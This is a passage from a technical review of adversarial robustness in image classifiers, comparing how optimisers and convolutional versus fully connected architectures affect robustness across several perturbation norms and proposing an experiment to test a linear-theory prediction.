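For such pairs, gradient descent is never worse in ℓ2 or ℓ∞, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and sign gradient descent is never worse in ℓ1. The order measured under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks agrees with this linear theory, but the same order would appear if Adam and RMSProp produced networks that are weaker in every norm. Testing with an ℓ1 attack could distinguish the two explanations, because the order should reverse in ℓ1 only under the linear theory. None of the three kinds of perturbation in the experiment was an ℓ1 attack.

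Some results also don't fit any linear classifier. On Caltech101, a dataset of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object, 44 per cent of test images withstood an ℓ2 attack of size 1 on the Adam network. Gaussian noise with variance 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.22 in every direction. To do as much damage to a linear classifier as a worst-case perturbation of length 1, the noise would have to be about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean, which almost never happens even with a hundred rival classes. If the network were linear, at least 44 per cent of the noisy images should therefore have kept the right label, but only 20 per cent did. Unless the attack missed many small perturbations or clipping changed the noise, the network's score must curve strongly between an image and its noisy copy. The noise moves the image much farther than the attack does, though only a little in any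 one direction.

### Noise in one frequency band at a time

Ma and colleagues explain SGD's advantage by frequencies that the classifier doesn't need. They removed more than half of the cosine coefficients from the training images, either the weakest or the highest in frequency. Networks trained on what remained classified unaltered test images about as well as networks trained on the full images. The training loss therefore barely constrains how a network responds to the removed frequencies. In the earlier linear regression example, sign gradient descent, unlike gradient descent, added weight at a frequency absent from the data.

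To check this on deep networks, they divided the cosine coefficients into ten equal bands, ordered from low to high frequency. They added Gaussian noise to one band at a time and averaged the drop in accuracy over ten noise samples per image. Noise in the lowest band reduced the accuracy of all three networks about equally. In higher bands, the effect on the SGD networks soon faded, but the Adam and RMSProp networks often remained sensitive. On CIFAR-100, those networks were especially sensitive to noise in bands 5 to 7 (counting from 0).

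This measurement tests the explanation, because it could have shown equal sensitivity in every band. It also bears indirectly on the Fourier prediction. The networks had the same convolutional architecture, but their sensitivity to high frequencies depended on the optimiser, so architecture alone can't determine a network's Fourier robustness. This is consistent with the linear theorem, which covers gradient descent but not sign gradient descent.

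But the test doesn't measure a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. On a linear classifier, random noise in a band changes the score in proportion to the ℓ2 norm of the weights in that band, while a Fourier-ℓ∞ attacker changes it in proportion to the sum of their magnitudes. With 100 coefficients in a band, that sum can be from 1 to 10 times the ℓ2 norm, depending on how evenly the weights are spread.

Ma and colleagues also compared the networks' Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, and it corresponds to the dual norm of w for a linear classifier. Computing it exactly for a deep network is impractical, so they used an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. Networks trained with SGD had the smallest bound on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10 the bounds were 26.8 for SGD, 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp.

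The ranking of these bounds matches the robustness results better than their sizes do. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4 per cent above SGD's, but its accuracy, averaged over the perturbations, was 10 percentage points lower. On Caltech101, RMSProp's bound was 75 per cent above Adam's, but its average accuracy was only 2 points lower. One reason may be that the bounds are not divided by score margins.

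### Adversarial training on MNIST

Gradient descent does not always have an advantage over sign-based methods. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on ℓ∞-perturbed MNIST digits with gradient descent and with sign gradient descent. The first networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and no bias terms, and had to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart. In ordinary training, the two methods gave similar test accuracy. With perturbations of size 0.2, networks trained by either method classified every perturbed training image correctly, but sign gradient descent gave 4.11 percentage points higher accuracy on perturbed test images, averaged over three runs. Late in training, the networks trained with gradient descent also overfitted and became less accurate on perturbed test images, while those trained with sign gradient descent did not.

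With convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the order reversed, and gradient descent gave higher accuracy under attack. Its lead grew with fewer training images or larger perturbations.

The convolutional result has the same order as the earlier two-point linear example, and the fully connected result has the opposite order. Tsilivis and colleagues had not predicted a direction for either network, because no one knows which notion of margin governs a nonlinear network under attack. They tested a weaker claim, that the training method matters more when training includes the attack, and their results support it.

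Convolution may have contributed to the reversal, but so could the convolutional networks' other differences, which were offsets and ten classes instead of two. Both experiments used only ℓ∞ attacks, so neither measured Fourier robustness.

### Comparing architectures by frequency

A 2020 study by Ortega Caro's group included the missing control. It compared fully connected networks, convolutional networks with either full-width or narrow filters, and locally connected networks, which have narrow filters but use different weights at each position.

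For a linear classifier, the ℓ2 radius divided by the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius is exactly ‖ŵ‖₁/‖w‖₂, regardless of the score margin. A small value means the classifier resists Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations comparatively well. The table gives this ratio, computed from the average norms that Ortega Caro and colleagues measured in linear models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Linear model | Fourier-ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | Ratio |
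|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 2,232 | 547 | 4.1 |
| Full-width filters, one hidden layer | 1,598 | 545 | 2.9 |
| Narrow filters, one hidden layer | 2,623 | 501 | 5.2 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 2,168 | 554 | 3.9 |
| Full-width filters, three hidden layers | 1,418 | 523 | 2.7 |
| Narrow filters, three hidden layers | 2,392 | 499 | 4.8 |

Models with full-width filters have the lowest ratios, as the theory predicts, and models with narrow filters have the highest. The ratio for full-width models falls slightly with depth. Ortega Caro and colleagues state that convolutional models have smaller Fourier-ℓ1 norms, but their measurements support this only for full-width filters. At equal score margins, the shallow model with narrow filters would have a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius 15 per cent smaller than the fully connected model's and an ℓ2 radius 9 per cent larger.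 Since image networks normally use narrow filters, the prediction could be backwards for them. However, these average norms are only weak evidence about actual radii.

The same study also tested whether the preference for few frequencies holds in nonlinear networks. The researchers added a faint signal, different for each class, to a random 20 or 10 per cent of the Fourier coefficients of every CIFAR-10 image. A network that favours sparse spectra should detect such a signal more easily. The table gives test accuracy for the ReLU networks.

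| Network | No hidden signal | Signal in 20% of coefficients | Signal in 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48.5% | 59.6% | 54.9% |
| Full-width filters | 52.4% | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Narrow filters | 56.7% | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Halving the number of coefficients that carried the signal lowered the fully connected network's accuracy and raised that of the network with full-width filters. This is expected if full-width convolution favours a small Fourier-ℓ1 norm even with ReLUs, and it's the best evidence among these experiments that the training result extends beyond linear networks. But it concerns which features a network learns, not how large a perturbation it withstands. The networks with narrow filters were best at finding the signal, although their linear versions had the largest Fourier-ℓ1 norms on ordinary images. Being good at using a sparse signal therefore doesn't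 guarantee a small norm when there is no such signal.

The study's attacks don't show which architecture is more robust either, because an ℓ∞ attack succeeded on at least 99.7 per cent of images for every network tested.

In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, the published version of this work, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) focus on the perturbations' frequencies. For each network, they found the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this frequency was higher for narrow filters than for full-width filters or locally connected layers. The pattern was different on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Among networks trained on ImageNet, purely convolutional ones had higher-frequency perturbations than vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine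 them without convolution.

These comparisons include the control that the RobustBench evaluation lacks, but they test something different, because the Fourier-ℓ1 norm weights low and high frequencies equally.

The spectrum of a perturbation also doesn't reliably indicate the spectrum of the weights. In the 2020 study, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.24 to 0.35 for linear models. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack may need only some of the features a model uses. The ℓ∞ attack may also add frequencies that are not in the gradient when it takes the gradient's signs.

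### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would divide a convolutional network's radius by that of a matched fully connected network in each of four norms: Fourier-ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Two earlier linear examples suggest what to look for in these ratios.

| Training data | Fourier-ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image (3, 1, 1, 1) and its negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
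| The dot on a background of 0.001 and its negative | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The full prediction, including fragility, requires a number above 1 in Fourier-ℓ∞ and a number below 1 in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If convolution simply made a network weaker, all four numbers would be below 1. Measuring in only one norm can't distinguish these cases.

The experiment could start with two classes of CIFAR-10 and fewer than 3,072 training images, so that a hyperplane almost certainly separates the classes. A convex solver can then compute the best linear radius in every norm. The networks would have two layers and no offsets. The first layer would be fully connected, use full-width circular filters, or use narrow filters, and each design would have a linear and a ReLU version. Gradient descent would train all the networks on the same images, from small starting weights. They should be compared at several equal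 values of the training loss, because both the Fourier advantage and the spatial fragility can appear very late.

When comparing the robustness of networks, matching their training matters as much as matching their architecture. Ma and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on Imagenette, where its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 was 6.2 per cent, compared with 70.7 per cent for the convolutional network. This gap is weak evidence about the effect of convolution, because the transformer had already been trained on ImageNet with Adam, and SGD adjusted only its final layers.

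For the linear networks, the distance formula and the solver give exact margin ratios on the training images. For the ReLU networks, no method gives the best possible radius, so one has to compare the networks with each other. Attacks give only an upper bound on a radius, which is the size of the smallest perturbation they find. The gradient-based bounds in the previous section can give a guaranteed minimum, which may be far lower. The measurements also need to be fine enough to detect a Fourier-ℓ∞ advantage of about 40 per cent, the size that the norms measured on CIFAR-10 suggest.

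To compare accuracy on new images instead, one can set the limit in each norm so that the largest allowed ℓ2 length is the same. For 32 × 32 colour images, the limits could be 8/255 in ℓ∞ and Fourier-ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2 and ℓ1. The match is imperfect for ℓ1, because a perturbation can reach that length only by changing a single pixel value by 1.74, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

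Another control would be to shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way and retrain the networks. This would separate the effect of the architecture from that of natural images. The shuffle leaves the best ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii unchanged and shouldn't affect the fully connected networks beyond random variation, but it breaks up broad patterns and spreads their energy over many frequencies. The linear theory predicts that the network with full-width filters will still approach the best Fourier-ℓ∞ radius, now computed on the shuffled pixels. Its ℓ2 margin ratio should usually rise, because no single wave describes the difference between the classes as well as before.
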